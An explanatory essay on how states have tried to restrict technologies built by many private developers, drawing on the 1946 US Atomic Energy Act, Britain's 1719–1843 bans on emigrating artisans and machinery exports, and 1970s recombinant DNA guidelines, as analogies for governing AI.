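# State restriction of technologies developed by many private actors: historical cases and what they suggest for AI

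## What states restrict, and why many private developers make it harder

State restriction of a technology is the use of law to limit who may learn how it works, make it, sell it or use it. Governments find this easiest with technologies they developed themselves. It is harder when, as often happens, firms, universities, clinics or individuals outside government developed the technology and already know how to make it. Britain faced this problem in the eighteenth century, when Parliament tried to stop machinery, and the artisans who understood it, from leaving the country. Later governments faced it with recombinant DNA, encryption, supercomputers, synthetic drugs and heritable changes to human genes, and they now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), in both the chips and the models. People now cite the older cases as evidence in arguments about AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues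 That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, noted that people already use comparisons between AI and other things to justify proposals for governing it.

A restriction is meant to limit diffusion, the spread of the ability to make or use a technology from its first developers to others. How much a state can limit diffusion depends on where it applies the restriction and how many people the restriction has to cover.

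### Five targets

A state can restrict knowledge, skilled people, inputs, finished products or uses. Each target has its usual instrument.

The standard tool for restricting the spread of knowledge is the secrecy order, which forbids disclosing an invention or a finding. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a survey of the US government's legal tools, describes the American version. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can block disclosure of a patent application when disclosure would harm national security. The order covers only what someone tries to patent, which excludes most academic work. A softer tool is prepublication screening, in which researchers send their drafts to a government body that may recommend cuts. US officials have introduced it for cryptography and biotechnology.

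People also carry knowledge with them when they leave a country, and a blunt way to prevent this is to ban emigration. Modern governments more often control what foreigners may learn. They vet visa applicants, and the United States also restricts "deemed exports". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a regulation of the Commerce Department's export-control office, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A company can therefore break export law by sharing technology with its foreign staff in the United States. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can count as a release, and so can letting someone see equipment if that reveals how it works. The rule exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents of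 the United States, according to the guidance in the Bureau's *Deemed exports*.

Inputs are the materials, components and machines that a technology needs. States restrict them through licences, which are permissions to hold, trade or work with them. Licensing works best at a chokepoint, meaning an input, supplier or step that most users depend on and few actors control. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, judge that a state may be able to control physical items when critical raw materials or components come from few sources. They expect attempts to deny access to fail when a technology is almost entirely software. Vermeer reaches a similar view from his historical cases. He finds that governments do classify and protect information, but that the effective systems of control have mostly focused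 on physical assets.

States usually restrict finished products through export controls, which legally require people to get government permission before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review of US policy at the end of the Cold War, ranks these controls from a total embargo, through a licence for each sale, to a requirement only to keep records after the goods have gone.

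The remaining option is to restrict how a technology is used. A government can attach conditions to its research funding, but these bind only the laboratories that take the money. A criminal ban binds everyone in the country, but someone then has to find the violators.

### When the state owns the field: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States once restricted all five at the same time. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of the field from the army, which had built it up in wartime secrecy through the Manhattan Project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the exclusive owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned the material itself, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, whoever had made it. Private researchers could hold small amounts but not own them. Uranium ore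 could remain privately owned, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer more than trivial quantities without a licence. Congress also made it unlawful to build an atomic weapon without authority, or to take any part in producing fissionable material abroad. Commercial uses needed a licence. Before issuing one, the Commission had to send a report on the use to the President, who forwarded it to Congress. The Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days.

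Congress also restricted knowledge. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Contractors and licensees could not give their staff access to the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated each person's character, associations and loyalty.

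Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the data were "born classified," meaning they fell under the Act as soon as anyone originated them, even a private person working with private money. No official had to declare them secret. In principle, a researcher without a clearance could make a discovery and then lose the right to possess it. Congress had considered a narrower rule. The first draft of the bill, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found the line between them too hard to draw.

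The Act's control of fissionable material probably mattered more than its secrecy, though the secrecy is more famous. A bomb needs this material, only a few enormous plants could make enough of it, and the government owned them all. This control also let Congress be somewhat generous towards private science. It directed the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for any recipient to build a weapon. A state that rations the one indispensable ingredient of a technology can let a fair number of outsiders work on it.

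The government loosened even these controls once industry saw a market. American firms wanted to build power reactors, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave them access to much more information. From 1955 they could apply for permits to see restricted data with civil uses. In 1964 Congress also allowed private ownership of the nuclear material, but specified that this did not reduce the government's power to regulate it.

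### What changes when many can build it

Few technologies begin under a government monopoly. According to the National Academies, Cold War export controls were feasible because of unusual conditions. The most advanced technologies came almost entirely from the United States and its allies, largely at government initiative and for weapons programmes. Gallagher and colleagues describe nearly the opposite today, with the private sector as the main source of innovation and often independent of government control and resistant to it.

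When many private developers work on a technology, a government has more to watch. The Atomic Energy Commission had a short list of plants to inspect. Fischer and colleagues doubt that a government could run even a voluntary screening of AI papers, outside a few narrow subfields, because the research community is so large. For products, the same problem is discussed as controllability, which means how far a government can enforce a restriction on a product given its size, number, price and ways of being sold. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) used the microprocessor as an example. Manufacturers made the common types in runs of 100,000 or more, and tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase. Owners replaced a faulty one instead of having it repaired, so the maker had no reason to see it again. Custom-built parts were easier to control because they existed in smaller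 numbers, went to fewer buyers and had no ready substitute.

Other people can also make the same discovery independently. Scientists worried about this before there was any law on the subject. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission, for fear that Germany would use them. Few scientists were involved by modern standards, but the attempt still failed that year, partly because the Americans could not reach an agreement with the French group under Frédéric Joliot and partly because they disagreed among themselves. By 1940 the scientists were holding papers back. Quist thinks the most important was probably one reporting that graphite would work very well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the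 war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. The success of the secrecy depended on this mistake, since a correct German measurement would have made the American silence useless.

The independence of private developers matters as well as their number. For a long time the Atomic Energy Commission could get private parties to comply by asking. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to give up private research on enriching uranium by gas centrifuge. The companies had been working under access permits from the Commission, and all four stopped. Then in 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* refused to drop an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government won a preliminary injunction, but abandoned the case when essentially the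 same information was published independently elsewhere. According to Quist, this was the only time the government went to court over restricted data against a private party that would not comply.

Private developers usually want to sell what they make, so they have a lasting interest in getting restrictions repealed. Firms with lawful business can campaign for repeal, whereas spies and smugglers only need to evade the restrictions. Gallagher and colleagues expect restriction to become harder as the civilian market grows. A large market attracts private investment and lowers costs, and it becomes hard to write a control that keeps the product from an adversary without reducing profits, slowing innovation, tempting firms into illicit sales and provoking opposition at home.

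Private developers' best argument against a restriction is usually foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers the restricting state does not control. In the United States, this is a formal ground for relief from controls imposed for national security. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, as they stood in June 2026, an exporter has 90 days after the bureau refuses a licence to make the claim. The exporter must show that the country in question can actually obtain the item from a source outside US jurisdiction, that the quality is comparable, and that there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. The Secretary of Commerce has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary approves the licence, unless there is a foreign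 policy reason to refuse, and may also consider lifting the control. The President can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments concerned to eliminate the foreign supply.

A competitor overseas gives a domestic firm a legal case against export controls as well as a grievance. In 1988 Congress went further and, according to the National Academies, barred unilateral national security controls on any item available abroad. Congress now holds, in the U.S. Code, that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that unilateral controls on goods widely available abroad are generally less effective. But agreement among supplier countries is demanding, because they have to settle which buyers to refuse, which items to cover, how to license and police the trade, and what to do about a member that cheats. Each new country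 with a capable industry also has to be persuaded.

### Seven questions and three measures of success

Restrictions as different as a ban on emigrating artisans and a limit on computer exports become comparable if one puts the same questions to each:

- How many actors were capable of making or using the technology?
- What did the state restrict?
- What was the chokepoint, if there was one?
- How did the authorities detect violations?
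- What leaked?
- How long did the rule last?
- How did it end?

The 1946 Act had to cover only one capable actor in the United States, the government with its contractors. It restricted everything, and the chokepoint was fissionable material. The government relied on the Federal Bureau of Investigation, compulsory reports and frequent inspections to detect violations. Information had leaked before the Act passed, and Soviet espionage against the atomic programme was in the news in the first months of 1946.

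How long a restriction lasted and how it ended need more careful definition. The 1946 Act lasted eight years, but its rule on restricted data passed into the 1954 Act with little change, and in 2001 the Secretary of Energy applied it to privately generated information about separating isotopes by laser. Repeal here means that a restriction ends through abolition, lapse or court ruling, while relaxation means that the state raises a threshold or widens an exemption but keeps the rule. The state relaxed the atomic controls over a long period.

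Whether a restriction succeeded depends on whether its goal was to stop anyone outside a permitted group from ever getting the technology, to delay its spread, or to shape how people use it even as the ability spreads. Cold War officials accepted delay as a goal; the National Academies describe their aim as "denying or retarding" Soviet access. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed later efforts to keep dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) from states seeking weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that denial "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states and spurred some of them to develop their own technology. Delay is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure because it requires estimating when the technology would have arrived without the restriction, and the cases people remember are a poor guide to that.

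The verdict on nuclear controls depends on the goal and the period considered. If the purpose of the 1946 Act was to keep the bomb American, it failed within about three years, when the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The longer record looks much better. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, out of dozens with the capability, and one of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Civil nuclear power also spread widely, which counts as a success in shaping use. But Vermeer accepts that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing peaceful nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, even as it produced much of the system that now restrains them. The controls also don't explain every case in which a state did not acquire nuclear weapons. A government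 able to build a bomb may have reasons of its own not to, and the count of ten does not distinguish such governments from those that could not get the material.

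## Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machinery, 1719 to 1843

Eighteenth-century Britain's new machines for spinning, weaving and working metal came from private workshops and mills, and the people who built and ran them carried much of the technology in their heads. The state had no equivalent of fissionable material to guard. Parliament tried to keep both the machines and the people in the country. In 1824 it lifted the ban on artisans emigrating, and in 1843 it lifted the ban on exporting machinery.

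### What Parliament banned

Parliament's first ban, in 1696, covered only the export of the frame for knitting silk stockings. William Gladstone, who introduced the repeal bill of 1843 as President of the Board of Trade, noticed that the 1696 act called the craft a "mystery". According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he thought this word reflected the theory behind the ban, which was that machine making was a kind of secret that Britain could keep with the right precautions.

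French agents had been hiring away British craftsmen, and in 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice an artisan in wool, metal, clockmaking or any other manufacture to go abroad. In April 1814 the government set out the penalties in The Gazette, its official newspaper. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence. An artisan already working abroad had six months to come home once a British ambassador or consul warned him. If he stayed, he could no longer inherit or buy land in Britain, he forfeited his property to the Crown, and the law treated him as an alien. A magistrate could also have an artisan arrested on a sworn complaint that he was preparing to leave, and a court could then jail him until he gave security that he would stay.

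Parliament made the penalties much heavier in 1750. A recruiter now forfeited £500 for each artisan and spent a year in prison, and both penalties doubled for a repeat offence. The same act banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk goods. An exporter lost the tools and £200, and a captain who knowingly took them aboard lost £100. A customs officer who knowingly let them through lost £100 and his job, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014), a transcript of the whole notice.

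From 1774 Parliament extended the ban to the industries that were changing fastest. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), a study based on the Board of Trade's records, lists further textile acts in 1774, 1781 and 1782 and acts for the metal trades in 1785 and 1786. The 1786 act also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. By then it was illegal to export cotton, iron or steel machinery, or any part, model or plan of it. The Irish Parliament passed its own act against enticing artisans abroad and exporting tools in 1785.

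The Board of Trade coordinated much of the enforcement. Customs officers searched ships and seized tools, magistrates dealt with artisans, and consuls looked out for emigrants abroad. Parliament also offered rewards. Whoever sued an offender under the 1750 act kept half the penalty, and an officer who seized tools kept half the auction proceeds. Most of the consuls were ineffective. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, mentions one exception, an energetic consul in Philadelphia who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

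### How the technology got out

Gladstone explained in 1843 why customs officers found it harder to control exports than imports. They could still seize smuggled brandy after it had passed the port, but not a machine that had already sailed. Britain also had no general system of export duties, so it had no staff to open every outgoing parcel, and Gladstone thought the country would never pay for one.

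Officers who opened a crate also had to recognise what was in it. Customs men told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that they found it very hard to tell prohibited machines from permitted ones, as the MP Joseph Hume reported in Hansard the following year. Exporters took advantage of this. Hansard's *exportation of machinery*, from a Commons debate of February 1841, includes the story of a man who declared 500 "spiral cutters", which shear the nap off woollen cloth, as chaff cutters, a farm tool, and boasted about it after shipping them.

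Machines were even harder to recognize when exporters took them apart. The Earl of Dalhousie told the Lords, as Hansard records, that exporters sent machines out in pieces, none of which was a prohibited article by itself, even when the officer could clearly see what it belonged to. One witness claimed that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way. Officers had to auction what they seized, a rule Parliament had meant as an incentive. But the pieces were worthless without the rest of the machine, and according to Gladstone, either nobody would buy them or the original owner bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them again.

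Foreigners could get British machine designs without getting the machines. An inventor who wanted a British patent had to file a description clear enough for another machinist to follow, and any foreigner could get a copy from the patent office, as Hume complained in 1824 in Hansard's *artizans machinery combination laws*. Encyclopaedias also printed drawings. When the MP Henry Warburton raised this in 1826, Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, replied that engineers had made many improvements since the encyclopaedia in question came out in 1821. According to Hansard, Warburton called out that the improvements were therefore secrets, and Peel asked why the country should not profit from them. Warburton estimated that nine-tenths of British machinery was already open to all Europe.

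Emigrating artisans had to swear an oath at the customs house, and William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade in the 1820s, said the law had produced nothing but perjury. Few artisans left a record of lying, but Jeremy found one. When Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, reached Boston with his tools around 1817, American customs men asked how he had left England without swearing falsely. He answered by citing the poet Samuel Butler's idea that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it.

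By the 1830s smuggling machinery was a regular business. Machine makers put the smuggling premium at 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machines and 10 to 25 per cent for small ones, with an average of 25 per cent for everything a cotton mill needed. A company at Cambrai in northern France offered to deliver any British machine to the Continent for an extra 25 per cent.

### Slater, Cockerill and Lowell

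The three best-known transfers of British textile technology took different routes. Samuel Slater had served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning frame had made factory spinning possible. Slater sailed for the United States in 1789, by the usual account posing as a farm labourer and carrying no drawings. The merchant Moses Brown already had some spinning machines in Rhode Island, built by Americans from what they knew of English designs, but nobody could get them to work properly until Slater rebuilt them. By the end of 1790 Slater was spinning cotton by water power at Pawtucket.

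William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, took abroad the skill of making machines, which mattered more in the long run than the skill of using them. After time in Russia and Sweden, he settled in 1799 at Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium, and built carding and spinning machines for its manufacturers. In 1817 his son John set up a works at Seraing, near Liège, which grew into one of the largest engineering firms on the Continent. Customers of a firm like this had less need of British machines or emigrants.

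Francis Cabot Lowell, a wealthy Boston merchant, was neither an artisan nor a British subject, so the ban on emigrating artisans did not apply to him. He went to Britain in 1810, studied the power loom in its mills, and returned home in 1812. Parliament had banned the export of plans and models, but it could not stop him from remembering what he saw. He then built a working loom with the mechanic Paul Moody, and by 1814 their company was spinning and weaving cotton under one roof at Waltham, Massachusetts.

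All three cases are successes, which makes them a biased sample, because artisans who stayed in Britain for fear of the penalties are not remembered. But foreign recruiting went well beyond a few famous cases. John Holker, a Lancashire-born Catholic and Jacobite, spent decades finding English workers, tools and samples for the French government, according to ERIH's *ON EARLY TECHNOLOGY TRANSFER*. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a study of Britain and France in the eighteenth century, also finds that the French kept bringing over key workers and acquiring machinery despite the 1719 act.

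### Free artisans, licensed machines

In February 1824 Hume, a radical and a free trader, persuaded the Commons to set up a select committee on the artisan laws, the machinery laws and the laws against trade unions. He objected to the artisan laws partly on moral grounds. A gentleman could take his whole fortune to France and spend it there, while a workman, whose only property was his skill, could go to prison for trying to take it where it would earn more.

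The committee reported in May that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined artisan from leaving, under the existing laws or any new ones. According to Hansard, it had also found that many British artisans abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they expected to be punished. Huskisson had met the same problem in France, where he knew of factories where both masters and workers were British. The law was keeping British skill in foreign workshops, the opposite of what Parliament intended. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration the same year.

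Restricting machinery exports was harder because two British industries wanted opposite things. Machine makers wanted to sell abroad and complained that they were the only manufacturers who could not. The ban could even lead inventors to help foreigners. An inventor could patent a new machine on the Continent, but if he couldn't export it, he had to open a factory there or sell the patent to a foreign maker and teach him to build it.

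The textile manufacturers who bought the machines feared foreign competitors with the same equipment and cheaper labour. In 1824 and 1825, when British machine makers had an eighteen-month backlog of orders, the manufacturers also feared higher prices at home. They had a precedent in the Scottish spinners, who had once bought all their machines from Lancashire but soon learned to make their own. In 1826 the machine makers of Manchester petitioned for free export, saying they were out of work and starving. The town's Chamber of Commerce had already argued against it, warning that if the finer machinery went abroad, the artisans and manufacturers would follow.

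The government settled on licences. A second committee in 1825 favoured treating machinery like any other product, but recommended that until the law changed, the Privy Council should permit exports that seemed unlikely to harm British manufacturing. The Board of Trade handled the applications. Huskisson had already allowed the export of some machines, such as hydraulic presses, using a discretion he admitted was "perhaps not strictly legal". In 1826 he said his rule was to allow bulky machines containing a lot of raw material and refuse modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity.

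The idea made sense, but officials could measure bulk more easily than ingenuity. James Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, told the Commons in 1841 that in practice the Board passed any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half in diameter, so exporters could send even the cleverest machines abroad if they were heavy enough. The Board also let "tools" go freely, and by then the word covered planing machines twenty or thirty feet long as well as files and hammers. It also covered lathes that finished in hours work that had taken weeks by hand. Foreigners could therefore buy the machines for making the best British spinning machines, though not the spinning machines themselves. British policy had not kept up as technical skill moved from artisans' hands into blueprints and machine tools, a shift that the blog post on Jeremy's article also notes.

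By 1841 artisans, steam engines and most tools could leave without permission. Machines for preparing fibre needed a licence, and the ban still applied mainly to machines for the later stages of spinning. Recorded exports of machinery had grown from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840. The licences helped smugglers. Gladstone described exporters who got a licence for a large order and shipped it in parts, keeping a running account against the licence, so that no officer could tell whether the parts he was inspecting were the ones the Board had approved.

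Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester with many constituents in both industries, obtained a new committee in 1841. It voted six to five for full repeal over a vaguer call for change. But when one member moved that the committee could not recommend immediate and unconditional repeal, nobody else voted for the motion. On 19 June 1841, *The Spectator* ridiculed the manufacturers who had testified for the ban. They had admitted that an effective ban would have to cover hardware and even raw iron and steel. One of them, a Mr Westhead, said the business associations had sent nobody to support him because they were campaigning for free trade in corn and didn't want to look inconsistent.

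Gladstone's government licensed most cotton and woollen machinery in 1842, leaving out flax at the request of the linen trade. In August 1843 he moved to abolish the remaining bans. Hansard's *exportation of machinery* gives the main division as 40 votes to 15, late in a session when many members had left London. Parliament passed the repeal as part of a customs bill. Repeal followed eighteen years of relaxation, during which each exemption made the other bans harder to defend.

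### Whether the laws failed

Figures given by speakers in 1841 and 1843 suggest that the machinery law raised the price foreign buyers paid, though many of those speakers called it a dead letter. If a foreign spinner had to pay a smuggler 25 per cent extra to equip a mill, the ban worked as a tax on him, even though he could still get the machines. Tennent thought buyers paid as much as 50 to 75 per cent extra. Gladstone put the extra at 50 per cent before foreigners could make their own machines, and at 20 or 30 per cent once Belgian makers offered an alternative.

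A new flax mill at Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, while better machinery cost £4 10s to £5 in Belfast, a difference of at least £30,000 on 10,000 spindles. The cost of smuggling accounts for only part of the gap, because iron and coal cost more in Belgium and the building had room for 15,000 spindles. All these numbers are also a little suspect, since many came from machine makers who wanted the ban repealed and had reason to make smuggling sound easy.

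The best evidence that the ban had an effect comes from the cases where Britain relaxed it. The machine makers told Gladstone that Zurich firms had stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed the rules, because they could not compete with Lancashire. The export of flax machinery was still banned, and Zurich buyers were ready to order it from Leeds if they could do so without risk; otherwise they would buy from France and Belgium. Belgian makers also complained that British relaxation was driving them out of some lines. The ban had therefore protected foreign machine makers much as a tariff on British machines would have. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of wild speculation. A restriction that raises a rival's costs also gives the rival a reason to build its own industry, which can eventually wipe out the original advantage.

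Some contemporaries doubted that the ban on exporting machinery helped British textile makers much. Gladstone estimated that repeal would save a foreign buyer only 5 to 10 per cent on a machine, since he would still pay for carriage and import duty. Opponents of export had put machinery at no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it produced, so the saving on finished cloth would be half a per cent at most. Several witnesses in 1841, whose evidence appears in *The Spectator* of 1 May, thought skilled workers, cheap fuel, capital and machine shops near the mills mattered far more than owning the machines. One of them, a Mr Ashton, said he feared nothing from foreigners as long as Britain kept its artisans at home, although the ban on their emigration had ended in 1824.

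It is much harder to say how many years the laws delayed the spread of the technology. Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, and Slater had it working in Rhode Island 21 years later, in 1790. But those years included a war of independence, and American merchants had more profitable uses for their money than cotton mills. Jeremy's earlier study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, attributes the timing there to a combination of markets, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer. The bans may therefore have caused some of the delay, but this gives no reason to think they caused most of it. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity.

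Some opponents of repeal argued that the export ban could be enforced. Charles Hindley, who sat for the cotton town of Ashton, said in 1843 that instead of searching ships, the government could make machine builders submit regular lists of what they made, since the workmen and the whole district knew when an order was going abroad. Lord Stanhope proposed that makers should also report their customers. This register would have moved enforcement from the ports to the workshops, where the machines were still in one piece and easy to recognise. It would not have affected the artisans, the tools already abroad or the works at Seraing, and Parliament never tried it.

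## Recombinant DNA: rules that bound funded laboratories but not private firms

When American scientists became worried about gene splicing in the 1970s, the federal government relied mostly on research grants to control the work, whereas Parliament had tried to control British machinery through customs officers and magistrates. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, wrote safety rules and could cut off funding to laboratories that ignored them. This gave it no power over companies that took no federal money. Vermeer suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might be a model for AI that is widely accessible but very risky, so it matters whom the rules covered.

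Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. They usually splice a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides.

### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

At a research meeting in 1973, scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA research. They mainly feared creating a new disease by accident. Grace, in a study of the episode, gives cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example. The fear had some basis, because most of the experiments used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

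The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. It also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international conference. Nobody could enforce the pause, but at least one large company joined it. Johnson, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that the company halted its work until after the conference.

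About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They ended the pause and recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. According to Johnson, most of the invited scientists were molecular biologists from government and universities, and few were experts in infectious disease. The shortage of such experts turned out to be important because the question was whether a laboratory bacterium could start an epidemic.

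NIH's advisory committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, then held a public hearing, which many scientists resented. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 without waiting for the environmental impact statement that federal law seemed to require. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains that he went ahead because scientists were becoming less willing to follow the Asilomar agreements and critics in several towns were threatening to get local bans. The pause had worked for a while because everyone expected rules to replace it.

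### What the guidelines required

When NIH (1976) announced the guidelines, it acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each type of experiment.

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's microbiology laboratory. At P2, researchers did certain steps inside safety cabinets. At P3, air flowed into the laboratory so that germs were less likely to drift out. At P4, researchers did everything through glove ports in airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them.

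Biological containment meant using a host that would probably die if it escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had studied for decades and that doesn't normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers weakened the bacterium or the plasmid further, for example by making the bacterium depend on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory. Tests then had to show that no more than one in 100 million would survive in ordinary conditions. EK3 required the same result in animals. By January 1977 the director had certified only a few EK2 combinations, and nobody had submitted one for EK3, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977).

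NIH considered some experiments too dangerous to do even with these precautions. Singer lists six kinds:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, or from certain cancer viruses
- deliberately copying genes for very strong poisons, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
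- giving a microbe resistance to a drug when it doesn't acquire that resistance naturally, if this could make the drug less useful
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee made an exception.

Since the risks were speculative, NIH set the containment levels high and planned to lower them as it learned more. But it had written no procedure for revising the guidelines, and they barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

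### Grants as a means of enforcement

Fredrickson insisted on guidelines instead of regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them faster, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Researchers were supposed to comply out of professional duty and for fear of losing their grants. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for the research should not also regulate it. His worry was reasonable, though NIH's leverage came from funding the research.

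The first well-known violation happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which the guidelines covered. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich cloned the rat gene for insulin there, using a plasmid called pBR322. The advisory committee had recommended the plasmid in January, but the NIH director hadn't yet certified it. The head of Ullrich's department discussed the matter with an NIH official, and Ullrich then destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After NIH certified another plasmid in April, he repeated the work with that one. UCSF announced the cloning in May without mentioning the first attempt.

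Newspapers picked up the story in October. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly, when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The researchers claimed they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their error. But accounts differ on whether they learned of the problem on 4 February or 1 March, and on either date they apparently waited at least two and a half weeks. The experiment created no hazard, and the replacement plasmid may have been less safe than pBR322. The violation still shows that NIH had little ability to detect violations itself and depended on laboratories to recognise and report their own mistakes, at a time when several of them were racing to be first.

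### Firms outside the rules

Other federal agencies adopted the NIH guidelines for the research they paid for, but private companies remained free to ignore them. One of these was Genentech, a small start-up with no income. According to *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), it became the first organisation to synthesise and patent human insulin, ahead of groups at Harvard and UCSF, and licensed it to Eli Lilly for royalties. The same study attributes Genentech's commercial success to its goals, which differed from those of a university department, so its freedom from the guidelines may not be why it succeeded.

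Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and their compliance seems to have been voluntary, at least in the early years. Talbot, who was an NIH official, describes it as voluntary, as does Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress by a different Johnson from the one at Eli Lilly. The National Library of Medicine says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Fredrickson mentions an effort to use the regulatory agencies' existing powers over private research, but it began only with the revision of December 1978.

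In January 1980 NIH formalized the voluntary arrangement. Companies could register experiments, ask NIH to certify new hosts and plasmids, and have it check that their safety committees met the federal standard. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Several also asked permission to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria, which they needed to make insulin, growth hormone or interferon for sale. NIH approved these requests after its advisory committee studied them.

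Companies had good reasons to take part. They could point to federal approval if the public became alarmed, and their good behaviour made a compulsory law look less necessary. They also had a reason to hold back, because NIH, as Fredrickson admitted, had only a limited ability to protect trade secrets submitted to the committee. A count of registered companies doesn't show how many others stayed away, or what the registered ones left out.

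### Cambridge makes the rules compulsory

Cities could impose rules on private firms, which NIH could not. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings, where the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something like Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 work, according to "Current Opinion", an article in the radical science magazine *Science for the People*. The halt eventually lasted six months.

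The council asked seven residents to study the question. They included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they unanimously recommended allowing the research, with a few precautions beyond NIH's.

In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council voted 9 to 0 to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, which applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. An offender faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The city banned experiments that needed stricter containment than a P3 laboratory with an EK2 host, and it required an EK2 host for all P3 experiments. If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, a local committee had to approve the change before it applied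 in Cambridge.

Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the guidelines compulsory, as did the states of New York and Maryland. In 1981, when companies began to arrive in Cambridge, the council extended its rules. Councillor Saundra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

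The rules for companies were stricter than those for universities, but they didn't drive the industry away. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks clear local rules helped attract Biogen. He has an interest in saying so, and being near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology must have helped too. But the industry's growth makes it hard to argue that binding rules on private laboratories were unworkable.

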